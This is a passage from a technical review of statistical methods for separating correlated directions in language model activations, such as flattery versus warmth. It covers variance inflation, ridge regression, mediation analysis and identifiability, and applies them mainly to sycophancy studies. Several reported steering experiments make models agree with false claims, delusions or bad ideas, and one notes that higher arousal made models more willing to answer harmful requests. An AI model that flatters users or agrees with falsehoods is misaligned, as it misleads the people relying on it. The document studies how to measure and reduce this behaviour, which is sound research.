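| 0.95 | 10.3 | 220% | 0.999 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the two estimated directions almost coincide, even though the VIF is far below either threshold. The VIF measures how noisy the estimates would be in a regression that includes both traits. A difference in means doesn't adjust for the second trait, so its bias grows in proportion to the correlation and is already large when the VIF is close to 1. A low VIF is reassuring only to someone who then runs the regression, because it means that adjusting for the second trait will reduce precision only slightly.

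The VIF also covers only labelled traits. If flattering replies are also longer but nobody recorded length, the VIF between flattery and warmth will not reflect that correlation.

In the regression on human preferences by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, correlation between features was a smaller problem than a missing term. The most strongly correlated pair of weights had a correlation of about −0.3. Other features being equal, this implies a correlation of only about 0.3 between the features themselves, which would raise the variance of the estimated weights by about 10%. The regression had no term for agreeing with a user who is wrong, and no variance inflation factor (VIF) could have detected that omission.

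### How ridge penalties divide the credit

A common remedy for unstable weights is ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. For standardised features, the solution is

weights = (C + kI)⁻¹ R

where C is the matrix of correlations between the features, R lists the correlation of each feature with the outcome, I is the identity matrix and k sets the strength of the penalty. With k = 0, this is ordinary regression. As k grows, C matters less and less, and the weights approach R/k. In other words, they become proportional to the correlations that a researcher would get by looking at one feature at a time.

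A strong penalty therefore replaces noise with bias. Suppose we use ridge regression to estimate the two directions from the labels for flattery and warmth. With a correlation of 0.95 and a penalty of k = 0.1, the estimated direction for flattery is on average 0.64·v_A + 0.31·v_B, up to a common scale, so warmth gets about half as much weight as flattery. With a very large k, the estimate points along v_A + 0.95·v_B, which is the same direction as the difference in means. The bias is smaller when the correlation is 0.6, where k = 0.1 gives 0.87·v_A + 0.07·v_B.

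Ridge weights are more stable than ordinary regression weights, and similar features get similar weights, which makes them look more trustworthy. Sharma, Liu and colleagues saw both improvements in their data with a penalty of k = 0.1, but they warn that changing the penalty can drastically change the pattern of weights while hardly affecting predictive accuracy. People usually choose k to maximise accuracy on new data, which doesn't establish how credit should be divided among the features. It would be more informative to report the weights for a range of penalties and treat any conclusion that depends on k as unsettled.

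### Sycophancy as a mixture of personality traits

In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) propose that sycophancy might be a combination of more basic traits, for example roughly agreeableness minus conscientiousness. They took the basic traits from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six dimensions: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. For sycophancy and each HEXACO trait, they wrote 200 pairs of contrasting prompts and computed a difference in means in four small models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

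The sycophancy direction was closest to extraversion. It was also notably similar to honesty-humility, but had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. The paper suggests that modesty, one part of honesty-humility, may amplify sycophancy. This implies a positive relationship, which is surprising because in the HEXACO descriptions it is people low in honesty-humility who flatter others to get what they want.

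The omitted-trait formula could also explain both similarities. If the prompts for extraversion and sycophancy both bring out enthusiastic language, the two directions will share an enthusiasm component whether or not extraversion contributes to sycophancy. Jain and colleagues recognise this risk and plan to use more varied prompts to reduce the entanglement. They also present their results as preliminary. They compared the sycophancy direction with one trait at a time, so a trait could look similar only because it overlaps with another. They had also not yet tested whether adding or removing the traits changes sycophancy.

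Fitting all six traits jointly would account for the overlap among them but make the weights noisier. It would not remove the influence of enthusiasm if enthusiasm was not one of the six.

### When hundreds of traits share a few dimensions

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* that personality traits overlap a great deal. They computed directions for 385 traits in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. Each trait is a scale between two poles, such as warm and cold, and its direction is the difference in means between replies expressing one pole and replies expressing the other. They then correlated every pair of directions, producing a 385 × 385 matrix.

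For comparison, they built a second matrix from about 77 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters on the same traits. In this matrix, two traits are close if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other. The corresponding entries of the two matrices had a correlation of 0.765, which fell to 0.708 when they excluded pairs within groups of near-synonyms.

The model's directions are far from independent. Two components account for 59% of their variance, one related to intellectual competence and the other to social warmth. The directions for friendly, joyful, forgiving and kind all lie strongly along the warmth component. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively uses, is only 5.16.

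The average cosine between two trait directions was nevertheless just 0.003, but this average can hide overlap because the order of each trait's poles is arbitrary. Swapping warm–cold for cold–warm reverses the sign of every cosine that involves the trait, so positive and negative values can cancel. If the directions have similar lengths, a participation ratio of 5.16 implies a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.44, compared with about 0.02 for random directions in a space with 3,584 dimensions. A summary of the overlap between many directions should therefore average the squared or absolute cosines rather than the signed ones.

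Some of this overlap may come from the examples rather than the model. To get a reply that expressed cunning, Geng and colleagues told the model to be a specific character whom people had rated as extremely cunning. Such characters share other traits too. By the omitted-trait formula, those traits would enter the direction for cunning, and that alone would make the resulting matrix resemble the human one.

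A control experiment gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. For 220 traits, the researchers could also extract directions from prompts that named the trait but no character. The match with human ratings was 0.635 with these prompts and 0.775 with the original method on the same traits. The characters may therefore account for some of the match, but most of it remains without them. But a model told only to be friendly may also write cheerful and forgiving replies, so the control doesn't separate entanglement in the replies from entanglement in the representation. The study covered one model and did not test whether the model uses these directions.

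The result still matters for attempts to split sycophancy into parts, because 21 components capture 90% of the variance in all 385 directions. A researcher who wrote a sycophancy direction as a weighted sum of several dozen such traits would probably face severe collinearity, and quite different sets of weights would fit about equally well. Measuring how much of the sycophancy direction lies along warmth or competence as a whole would be safer than trying to separate the contributions of friendliness and kindness.

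### Scores that don't predict effects

Correlated traits can also mislead researchers who are trying to find which parts of a model produce a behaviour. Many look for these parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a learned list of thousands. They score each feature by how closely its activity follows the behaviour, then steer or ablate the features with the best scores.

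Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, asked whether such scores predict an intervention's effect. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language commonly spoken in Turkey. Ablating the feature that a scoring method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403.

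Their first result is a proof that scores computed from activations and outputs alone do not, in general, identify the effect of an intervention. A small case shows why. Suppose we have observed a model on only two prompts, with activations x₁ and x₂, and want to steer along a direction v at right angles to x₁ − x₂. Let F(x) be the model's output, and consider another possible model with the output

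F(x) + t·v·(x − x₁)

The added term is zero at both x₁ and x₂, so the two models match on everything we have observed. But their responses to a push along v differ by an amount proportional to t. Because t can be any number, positive or negative, the observations don't determine even the sign of the effect.

The same argument holds with more prompts for any intervention whose average change isn't exactly a combination of the observed differences between activations. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length, and no group had more than 11 prompts. Typically, over 99.9% of the length of a steering change lay outside what those prompts covered. A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more of that change, and a researcher who knew more about the form of F could rule out some alternatives. Anyone with access to the model's weights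 could more directly compute the gradient of F, its rate of change in every direction.

The second result explains how a prediction from a linear probe differs from the effect that the gradient implies. The probe fits the output to a feature's score across prompts and uses the slope as its prediction. The effect implied by the gradient, which the paper calls the intervention attribution, is the average over prompts of the intervention multiplied by the gradient. The gap between them is exactly

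probe's prediction − attribution = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance term

- The curvature term (the Stein residual in the paper) arises because a slope fitted across distant prompts can differ from the model's sensitivity at each of them. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations.
- The omitted-variable term arises because other parts of the activation vary together with the feature across prompts, while the intervention changes only the feature. Suppose two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts an effect of 1, but steering it has no effect.
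- The covariance term arises when the intervention is larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it, or less. Steering adds the same vector every time, so the term is zero. It can matter for ablation, which removes however much of the feature happens to be present.

The omitted-variable term is the same kind of bias that mixed warmth into the flattery direction. Guo and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families on tasks such as recalling capital cities and adding numbers. The attribution was typically only 3 to 5% of the size of the probe's prediction, while the curvature and omitted-variable terms were each typically 40 to 92%. The selected features had a median approximate VIF between 78 and 142, depending on the model, so features with good scores were strongly collinear with others.

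When the researchers ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97% of the cases where the ablation had any effect. The probes were correct in only 17 to 35% of these cases, which is worse than guessing, partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. The probes use only the last token of the prompt. In three of the models, about 30% or more of the selected features had an effect that the probe estimated as zero or close to it, and almost all of these features were never active at the last token.

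Steering at the last token is a fairer test, since the probe reads the position that the intervention changes. The researchers chose 380 cases with large probe slopes and steered by small amounts. The gradient predicted the direction of the effect every time, while the probe had the wrong sign in 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the model. Noise in the probes could explain many of these errors. But the two estimates still had opposite signs in 22 of the 80 cases where both were clearly different from zero. The probes' predictions were also typically more than 100 times too large, which noise does not explain.

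None of the tasks involved sycophancy, but the method would apply to it too. A researcher could compute the attribution of a proposed sycophancy direction twice, once for agreement with false claims and once for agreement with true ones. If the two values were similar, using the direction to suppress sycophancy would probably also suppress agreement with true claims.

However, gradients describe small changes, and steering often involves large ones. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 65 to 74% of the features that their main scoring method had selected. Gradients can therefore help researchers choose which directions to test, but measuring the effect on each kind of agreement at the strengths people use in practice still requires running the steered model.

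## Splitting an effect among several mediators

Suppose a user insists that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees. The insistence may have made the model more deferential, warmer, or both, and either change could have led it to agree. Causal mediation analysis divides an effect like this among the paths from cause to outcome. A variable on one of these paths, such as deference or warmth, is called a mediator.

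Statisticians developed the method mostly for studies of people, where nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. Researchers can run the same language model under both conditions, so they don't need some of the method's hardest assumptions, but dividing the effect among several mediators is just as difficult.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to gender bias in GPT-2 and similar models. In one of their examples, a model reads "The nurse said that" and gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" a probability of 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the ratio rises to 13.1. The mediator might be a neuron (one of the numbers in an activation) or an attention head (a component that moves information between token positions). Three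 effects describe what happens:

- The total effect is the change in the outcome when the input changes and the whole model responds.
- The natural direct effect is the change when the input changes but the mediator keeps the value it had for "nurse".
- The natural indirect effect is the change when the input stays "nurse" but the mediator takes the value it would have for "man".

Vig and colleagues express these as proportional changes. The examples below use plain differences.

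Researchers compute an indirect effect by activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, save the mediator's value from one run, and then run the model on the other prompt with the saved value in place. With a neutral prompt and a pressuring one, there are two ways to do this:

adding effect = agreement(neutral prompt, mediator from the pressured run) − agreement(neutral prompt)

removing effect = agreement(pressuring prompt) − agreement(pressuring prompt, mediator from the neutral run)

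The adding effect measures how much agreement the mediator can produce by itself, and the removing effect measures how much of the agreement depends on the mediator. Both have been called the "natural indirect effect". Vig and colleagues use the term for the adding effect, while *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the removing effect.

### An example with deference and warmth

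Let D stand for deference and W for warmth, and suppose that a model's agreement with the user is

agreement = D + W + k·D·W

The neutral prompt leaves D and W at 0, and the pressuring prompt sets both to 1, so the total effect of the pressure is 2 + k. Adding D alone to the neutral run raises agreement from 0 to 1. Removing D alone from the pressured run lowers agreement from 2 + k to 1, a loss of 1 + k. The figures for W are the same by symmetry.

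| | k = −1 | k = 0 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Adding D alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removing D alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of the adding effects of D and W | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of the removing effects of D and W | 0 | 2 | 6 |

When k = −1, the mediators are redundant, because either one alone produces the full agreement. A researcher who only removed mediators one at a time would conclude that neither deference nor warmth matters, and one who only added them one at a time would credit each with the whole effect. When k = 2, the mediators are synergistic, and the effects of removing each one add up to 150% of the total. The separate effects sum to the joint effect only when k = 0.

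The removing effect exceeds the adding effect by exactly k. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version for transformers, the networks behind current language models, in which the removing effect equals the adding effect plus an interaction term. The interaction depends on how far the mediator moves between the two prompts, how far the rest of the model moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. The interaction is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations between the two runs.

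So the choice of prompts affects how much the two effects differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each effect and compared the rankings. In GPT-2 small, the rankings correlated at 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.51 on a task of completing a date range with a later year, where the prompts differed more, and it fell to 0.10 on that task in the largest GPT-2 model. For sycophancy, changing only the user's number from 6 to 5 would probably produce little interaction, while comparing a neutral question with an angry paragraph could produce a lot.

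The credit each mediator gets depends on which one we turn on first. If we turn on deference first, it gets 1 and warmth gets 1 + k, where k is the interaction. If we turn on warmth first, it gets 1 and deference gets 1 + k. Averaging over the two orders gives each mediator 1 + k/2, but that split is a convention, since no experiment could show that half of the interaction belongs to deference. It is more informative to report the three effects separately, as 1 for deference, 1 for warmth and k for their interaction.

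Even this becomes impractical with more mediators. Three mediators can interact in four ways (three pairwise and one three-way), and ten can interact in 1,013 ways.

### Synergy and backups in real models

Vig and colleagues found that the separate effects of neurons in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Some of this gap may come from measuring effects as proportional changes. If two neurons each double the ratio of "he" to "she", each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple the ratio, which is an effect of 3. Because an interaction on one scale can vanish on another, a claim of synergy needs to specify the scale used.

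Attention heads were almost additive by comparison. On a different dataset, the sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect in every version of GPT-2. But the prompts in that dataset differed only in a pronoun, "she" or "he". Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this similarity to explain why the adding and removing effects of single heads were nearly equal there.

Because of interactions, removing more components can also have a smaller effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Performance fell less when they removed all 144 of the model's attention heads than when they removed only the 26 that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for the task.

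The same task provides the standard example of a backup. Some heads, called name movers, copy the right name into the output. Others do little until the name movers are removed, then take over. This differs from the redundancy in the table, where deference and warmth were both active from the start. Suppose instead that a pressuring prompt turns on only deference, but warmth comes on whenever deference is missing. Removing deference then leaves agreement at 1, because warmth replaces it. Holding warmth at 0 while removing deference reveals the role of deference, because agreement then falls to 0.

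Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, use this idea to score components, and call the ones they hold fixed "witnesses". When they held nothing fixed, removing the name movers from GPT-2 small reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 0.14, while removing the backups reduced it by 0.74. With witnesses, the effect of removal was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups, so the ranking reversed. Because researchers rarely know in advance which components to hold fixed, the method averages over many random choices of witnesses.

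Backups also limit what a researcher can learn by removing warmth from a warmth-trained model and checking whether it agrees less. If agreement stayed the same, warmth might still have been causing it, because deference could have taken its place. To rule warmth out, the researcher would have to remove it while holding deference fixed, or remove both.

### When one mediator affects the other

So far, the prompt has acted on deference and warmth separately. Now suppose that the prompt raises only deference, and that deference in turn raises warmth. Set k = 0, so that there is no interaction. The total effect is still 2. Removing deference also removes the warmth it caused, so agreement falls by 2. Removing warmth alone lowers it by 1. The two removing effects sum to 3, because the route

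prompt → deference → warmth → agreement

counts towards both. If the shares credited to separate mediators add up to more than 100%, then either the mediators affect one another, or they interact, or some other mediator pushes in the opposite direction.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) count the ways to divide an effect among several mediators. Their example is the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure, part of which may pass through body mass and part through a liver enzyme that body mass also affects. With two mediators in a known order, there are four paths: through the first alone, through the second alone, through both, and through neither.

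One way to divide the total effect is to switch the paths one at a time from their untreated to their treated state and record the change at each step. Four paths allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and each order gives a different formula for the division. All 24 formulas give the same answer if there are no interactions, but they can differ otherwise. Three mediators have eight paths and 40,320 orders.

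Daniel and colleagues suggest ways to make this manageable. One is to fold the shared path into one of the mediators, for example by counting every path through deference as part of deference's effect and only the path through warmth alone as warmth's effect. This leaves three effects to estimate instead of four, and the choice is easy to state. Averaging over all 24 divisions is also possible, but they know of no intuitive interpretation for the result.

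A deeper obstacle to isolating the path through deference alone is that deference would have to act on the reply as if the user had applied pressure, and on warmth as if the user had not. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl called such a variable a recanting witness in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005), by analogy with a witness who changes their story. They proved that when a recanting witness is present, experiments that set variables to chosen values do not, in general, determine the effect along the path.

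Their proof relies on the fact that different changes in individuals can produce the same averages. Suppose a treatment reduces the share of people with a symptom from two thirds to one third. One person in three may have lost the symptom while nobody else changed, or two in three may have lost it while the remaining third gained it. Each person in the experiment is either treated or not, so the data would look the same in both cases. But the effect along a path can differ between the two cases if it depends on each person's treated and untreated values together. This problem doesn't arise in linear models, where the averages are enough to calculate the effect.

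### Shifting distributions instead of individuals

Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, avoid the obstacle by asking what would happen if a mediator's distribution across the group shifted to what it would be under another treatment. This is less ambitious than asking what would happen if each individual's mediator took the value it would have had under that treatment. To estimate the effect through deference, for example, one holds the prompt at pressure and draws warmth from its neutral distribution, independently of deference. The effect is the difference in agreement between drawing deference at random from its distribution under pressure and drawing it from its neutral distribution. This works even if nobody knows whether deference affects warmth or the reverse.

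Independent draws remove any dependence between the mediators, so the division needs an extra term for it, and this term can account for the whole effect. Suppose deference and warmth each appear in half of a model's replies, whether or not the user applies pressure. They appear independently under neutral prompts, so a quarter of replies have both, but always together under pressure, so half have both. By the formula above, average agreement rises from 1 + k/4 to 1 + k/2. Neither trait has become more common, so the effect through each one is zero, and the entire increase of k/4 comes from the traits appearing together more often.

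The extra term was large in Vansteelandt and Daniel's own data. They studied 29,580 women with breast cancer in the north of England, comparing those in affluent areas with the rest. The affluent group's one-year survival was 2.8 percentage points higher. About 0.7 points came through age and stage of cancer at diagnosis, and only 0.02 through treatment considered separately. Another 0.7 points came through the dependence between these mediators, so an analysis that ignored it would have missed about a quarter of the difference. An advanced cancer made major surgery much less likely in the poorer group, and this link was weaker in the affluent group.

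Two mediators can also be correlated without either causing the other. For example, emotional topics might make a model both more deferential and warmer. *Causal mediation analysis in presence of multiple mediators uncausally related* (2020) examines this case. A researcher who analyses deference alone and doesn't record the topic will attribute some of warmth's effect to deference. The paper shows that the joint effect of both mediators can still be estimated correctly under its other assumptions, because the unrecorded common cause affects the outcome only through them.

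Estimating the separate effects requires a further assumption. In the paper's version, the correlation between the mediators must stay the same under every combination of treatments. That includes the correlation between the deference a person would show under pressure and the warmth the same person would show without pressure. No study of people can check this, because nobody can be in both conditions at once.

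### What becomes easier inside a network

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) illustrates the usual assumptions with a trial for unemployed people. Researchers invited 1,249 participants to workshops on job-search skills and sent another 552 a booklet of tips. They wanted to know whether the workshops reduced depression by helping people find work. Answering this requires knowing how depressed someone would be after attending a workshop if their employment were what it would have been with only the booklet.

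Since nobody can observe that combination, the analysis has to assume that employment and depression have no unmeasured common cause. It also has to assume that they have no common cause, measured or not, that the workshops affect, such as greater self-confidence. Finally, it needs a "cross-world" assumption, which no experiment can test: what a person's employment would be under one treatment is unrelated to how depressed that person would be under the other treatment with employment fixed.

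With a language model, a researcher can produce the missing combination in another run because, as Vig and colleagues point out, the response to the same sentence can be observed under any intervention. The researcher sets the mediator directly, so hidden common causes can't create a false link between the mediator and the reply. Running the same prompts with and without pressure lets the researcher calculate how deference under pressure correlates with warmth without pressure. Even a recanting witness is manageable, because code can pass one value of deference to the reply and a different value to the components that compute warmth.

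Exact measurement doesn't remove interactions, though. In the example with k = 2, the adding effect of 1 and the removing effect of 3 are both exact, so a researcher still has to choose the one that fits the question. The adding effect shows whether a direction could make a model sycophantic. A researcher who plans to suppress sycophancy by ablating the direction needs the removing effect.

In longer replies, the text the model has already written is another mediator. Once a model has written "You're right", those words become input for the rest of the reply, so an intervention that changed only the opening could alter everything after it. To separate this effect from any direct effect on the later text, a researcher could hold the opening words fixed and measure what the intervention still changes.

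### Choosing the mediator

Researchers in the trial can record employment directly, but researchers studying a network first have to decide which of the numbers inside it count as deference. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options. Neurons and attention heads are easy to find and set because they are already parts of the model, but often no single neuron corresponds to a concept. A direction that combines many neurons may match the concept better, but researchers need an extra tool, such as a probe, to find it, and the tool may find something else.

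Mueller and colleagues illustrate the risk with a model that refuses a request. The refusal might depend on a representation of toxicity, or on something that tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. Intervening on the wrong mediator could change the refusal in the same way as intervening on the right one.

The deference example shows what a badly chosen mediator does to the arithmetic. Suppose that the direction for deference includes 0.6 units of warmth, as the flattery direction did when warm replies were more common among the flattering ones. Adding one unit of this direction to the neutral run gives

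agreement = 1 + 0.6 + 0.6k

The true effect of deference is 1, but its apparent effect is 1.6 when k = 0 and 2.8 when k = 2. When k = −1, the apparent effect happens to be correct, so the contamination doesn't show in the estimate.

Researchers also have to choose what value a mediator takes when it is turned off. They can set it to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on one neutral prompt. The model may never reach zero deference in normal use, and an unnatural value can activate a route that the model otherwise leaves unused.

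### Positive emotion and sycophancy

In 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which the candidate mediators were emotions. Its researchers found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for emotion concepts such as happiness, love, calm and fear. Steering towards happy, loving or calm made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from positive emotions made it less sycophantic but harsher. This is entanglement under intervention, and it raises the question of which part of the positive emotions affects sycophancy. That part might be a wish for approval, which would then be the real mediator.

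A replication on two open models, Qwen 2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma 3 27B IT, tested this explanation. The researchers found emotion directions by averaging activations over thousands of short stories, each written to evoke one emotion. The emotions included a positive group (happy, loving and proud) and a compliance group (approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing). The compliance direction overlapped heavily with positive valence (how pleasant an emotion is), with a cosine of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma.

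The researchers then steered the models as the models answered 100 prompts containing delusions, bad business ideas, pseudoscience and similar claims, and another model judged the replies. Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's replies and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic. Steering towards positive emotions raised both rates and made the replies warmer. Steering towards compliance raised the rates to about 80% for Qwen and 62% for Gemma. Steering against positive emotions made Qwen harsher, as it had Claude, but Gemma never became harsh.

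Next, the researchers subtracted from each direction the part that lay along the other. The remaining positive-emotion direction still increased sycophancy. They report that the remaining compliance direction now lowered it instead, while the replies stayed warm. They conclude that approval-seeking does not drive sycophancy in this linear decomposition.

The evidence for a reversal is weak in Qwen, where sycophancy fell to about 18%, only slightly below the unsteered rate of about 20%. The evidence is much stronger that the compliance direction almost stopped increasing sycophancy, but the geometry allows more than one explanation for this. When two directions have a cosine of 0.74 and the component along the other is removed from each, the remainders have a cosine of −0.74. Steering along one remainder therefore largely means steering against the other, so their opposite effects are not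 independent findings.

Suppose that the model's true directions for compliance and happiness are at right angles, and that each estimated direction contains 0.44 units of the other trait for each unit of its own. The estimated directions would then have a cosine of about 0.74. Subtracting the overlap from the estimated compliance direction leaves −0.44 units of happiness for each unit of compliance. If compliance increased sycophancy, but less than 44% as strongly as happiness did, steering along this remainder would reduce sycophancy. Approval-seeking would then be a real but weaker cause of sycophancy, and the experiment would make it look like a protection against it. The warm tone of the replies counts somewhat against this explanation, since removing happiness should have made them cooler.

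The experiments also test only part of what mediation requires. For positive emotion to mediate the effect of a user's message, the message has to change the emotion, and the emotion has to change the reply. Steering tests only the second link, and because it works by adding the direction, it can show that the direction is sufficient to produce sycophancy but not that it is necessary. To complete the analysis, one could measure whether pressure from users moves activations along the positive-emotion direction, then undo that movement to see whether the model stops giving in.

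Positive emotion doesn't increase sycophancy on every test. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) steers models along two broader dimensions, valence (how positive or negative an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), and measures agreement with users' opinions on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Increasing arousal almost always increased sycophancy, but the effect of valence was less consistent. On a benchmark of political opinions, negative valence cut sycophancy from 78% to 47%. On a survey about language research, steering valence in either direction reduced sycophancy, from 97% to 91% with negative valence and to 85% with positive valence.

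More arousal also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, so arousal may affect compliance in general. But it can't easily explain Anthropic's result, because calm, a low-arousal emotion, increased sycophancy in Claude. The tests also differ, since a model can choose the option that matches a user's politics without endorsing a false claim. An emotion could affect one behaviour more than the other.

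*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports a related problem with steering a model to be warmer and less sycophantic at the same time. The steering directions for the two traits were correlated. Removing the sycophancy component from the warmth direction did not solve the problem, because steering against sycophancy alone still made the model much less warm, enough to outweigh the added warmth. The paper attributes this to overlap in the model's own representations, beyond the overlap between the two directions.

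To investigate this with mediation analysis, a researcher could steer against sycophancy while holding the warmth activations in later layers at their unsteered values. If the replies stayed warm, the loss of warmth must have passed through those activations, and holding them fixed might prevent it. If the replies still became colder, steering would be affecting their tone through some other route.

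## What must be assumed for a separation to be identified

In statistics, a quantity is identified when the data and stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. Activations alone, however many a researcher collects, don't identify separate directions for sycophancy and helpfulness. Assumptions are also needed, and several theorems show which ones are sufficient.

### Many descriptions fit the same activations

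Suppose that an activation is a weighted sum of trait directions:

h = V·c

The columns of the matrix V are the directions, and the list c gives the amount of each trait in a reply. Now take any invertible matrix R, meaning one whose effect another matrix, R⁻¹, can undo. Then

h = V·c = (V·R⁻¹)·(R·c)

The directions V·R⁻¹ with the amounts R·c therefore fit the activations exactly as well as V with c, even though R may mix the traits together.

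For example, let a be the amount of flattery in a reply and b the amount of warmth, with directions v_A and v_B. Choose R so that it keeps a but replaces b with the sum a + b, which we could call pleasantness. Then

h = a·v_A + b·v_B = a·(v_A − v_B) + (a + b)·v_B

The flattery score is the same in both descriptions, but its direction has changed from v_A to v_A − v_B, and both directions are correct. v_A is how the activation changes when flattery rises and warmth stays fixed, while v_A − v_B is how it changes when flattery rises and pleasantness stays fixed, which requires warmth to fall. So a trait's direction is defined only relative to the other traits on the list. This matters for helpfulness because a rating of overall quality may include some flattery, as pleasantness does here.

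In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the same argument to networks that learn features without labels, such as sparse autoencoders. Scrambling the features after the network encodes an activation, and unscrambling them before it decodes, leaves the reconstruction just as accurate. Sparse autoencoders are also trained to describe each activation with few active features, which rules out many scramblings, but several different sparse descriptions can still do about equally well.

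Labels remove most of this freedom. If a researcher knows a and b for every reply, R has to leave both scores alone. But this works only if the scores vary separately. Suppose every flattering reply is warm and no other reply is, so that a = b throughout. Then

h = a·(v_A + v_B)

and the data determine only the sum of the two directions. For any vector u, the pair v_A + u and v_B − u fits equally well. When the correlation between the traits was 0.95, about ten times as many examples made up for it. When the correlation is 1, no number of examples is enough.

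### Concepts that can vary freely

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, treat a concept as something one can change in isolation. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not, because a word can't undergo both.

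By this definition, sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement aren't causally separable either. A reply to a single claim can't be both, since the claim is either true or false. The two factors behind the agreement grid, whether the user is right and whether the model agrees, can vary freely, so it makes more sense to look for a separate direction for each factor than to expect the two kinds of agreement to lie at right angles. A model can still have the habit of genuine agreement without the sycophantic one, by agreeing with true claims and not with false ones.

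Park and colleagues also show that training doesn't settle what "at right angles" means. In their setup, the probability of the next word y after a text x is proportional to

exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

where λ(x) is the model's final vector for the text and γ(y) is its vector for the word. If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, all these products stay the same, and so do all the probabilities. The angles between directions do not. Take two word directions at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let A add half of the second coordinate to the first. The directions become (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), which have a cosine of 0.45.

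Training depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one version to the other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related point that "models represent concepts linearly" is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Anyone who treats the two versions above as the same can't also treat the cosine as a fact about the model.

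Park and colleagues respond by choosing a new way to measure angles, the causal inner product, in which causally separable concepts are at right angles by definition. They prove a formula for it under three conditions:

- At least one such measure exists.
- There are as many mutually separable concepts as the space has dimensions, and together their directions span it.
- Across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, separable concepts are uncorrelated. For instance, learning that a word is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

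Even then, the formula leaves one number per dimension free, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers. They make the simplest choice, which gives

⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = γ_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_Z

where γ_W and γ_Z are the directions for two concepts and Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary.

The causal inner product assumes that separable concepts are at right angles, so nobody can use it to prove that sycophancy and helpfulness are separable. One can still test whether this particular formula behaves as intended, because it uses only the vocabulary and not the concepts. Among 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs were nearly at right angles, and the exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as pairs of languages. Steering from male to female also made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making "King" more likely relative to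 "king".

However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this kind of orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. If so, finding it is weak evidence that two concepts are separable.

The method is also hard to apply to sycophancy. It needs pairs of single words that differ only in the target concept, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs. Sycophancy has none either, because whether "yes" is sycophantic depends on the question. Park and colleagues do not settle how their results carry over to intermediate layers, where most steering takes place.

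Researchers nevertheless rely on similar ideas when they steer models. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the usual reasoning that concepts that don't interfere logically have directions at right angles, so steering one ideally leaves the others unchanged. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial fraction of earlier work simply assumes linearity to justify probes and steering vectors.

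### Recovering concepts from varied datasets

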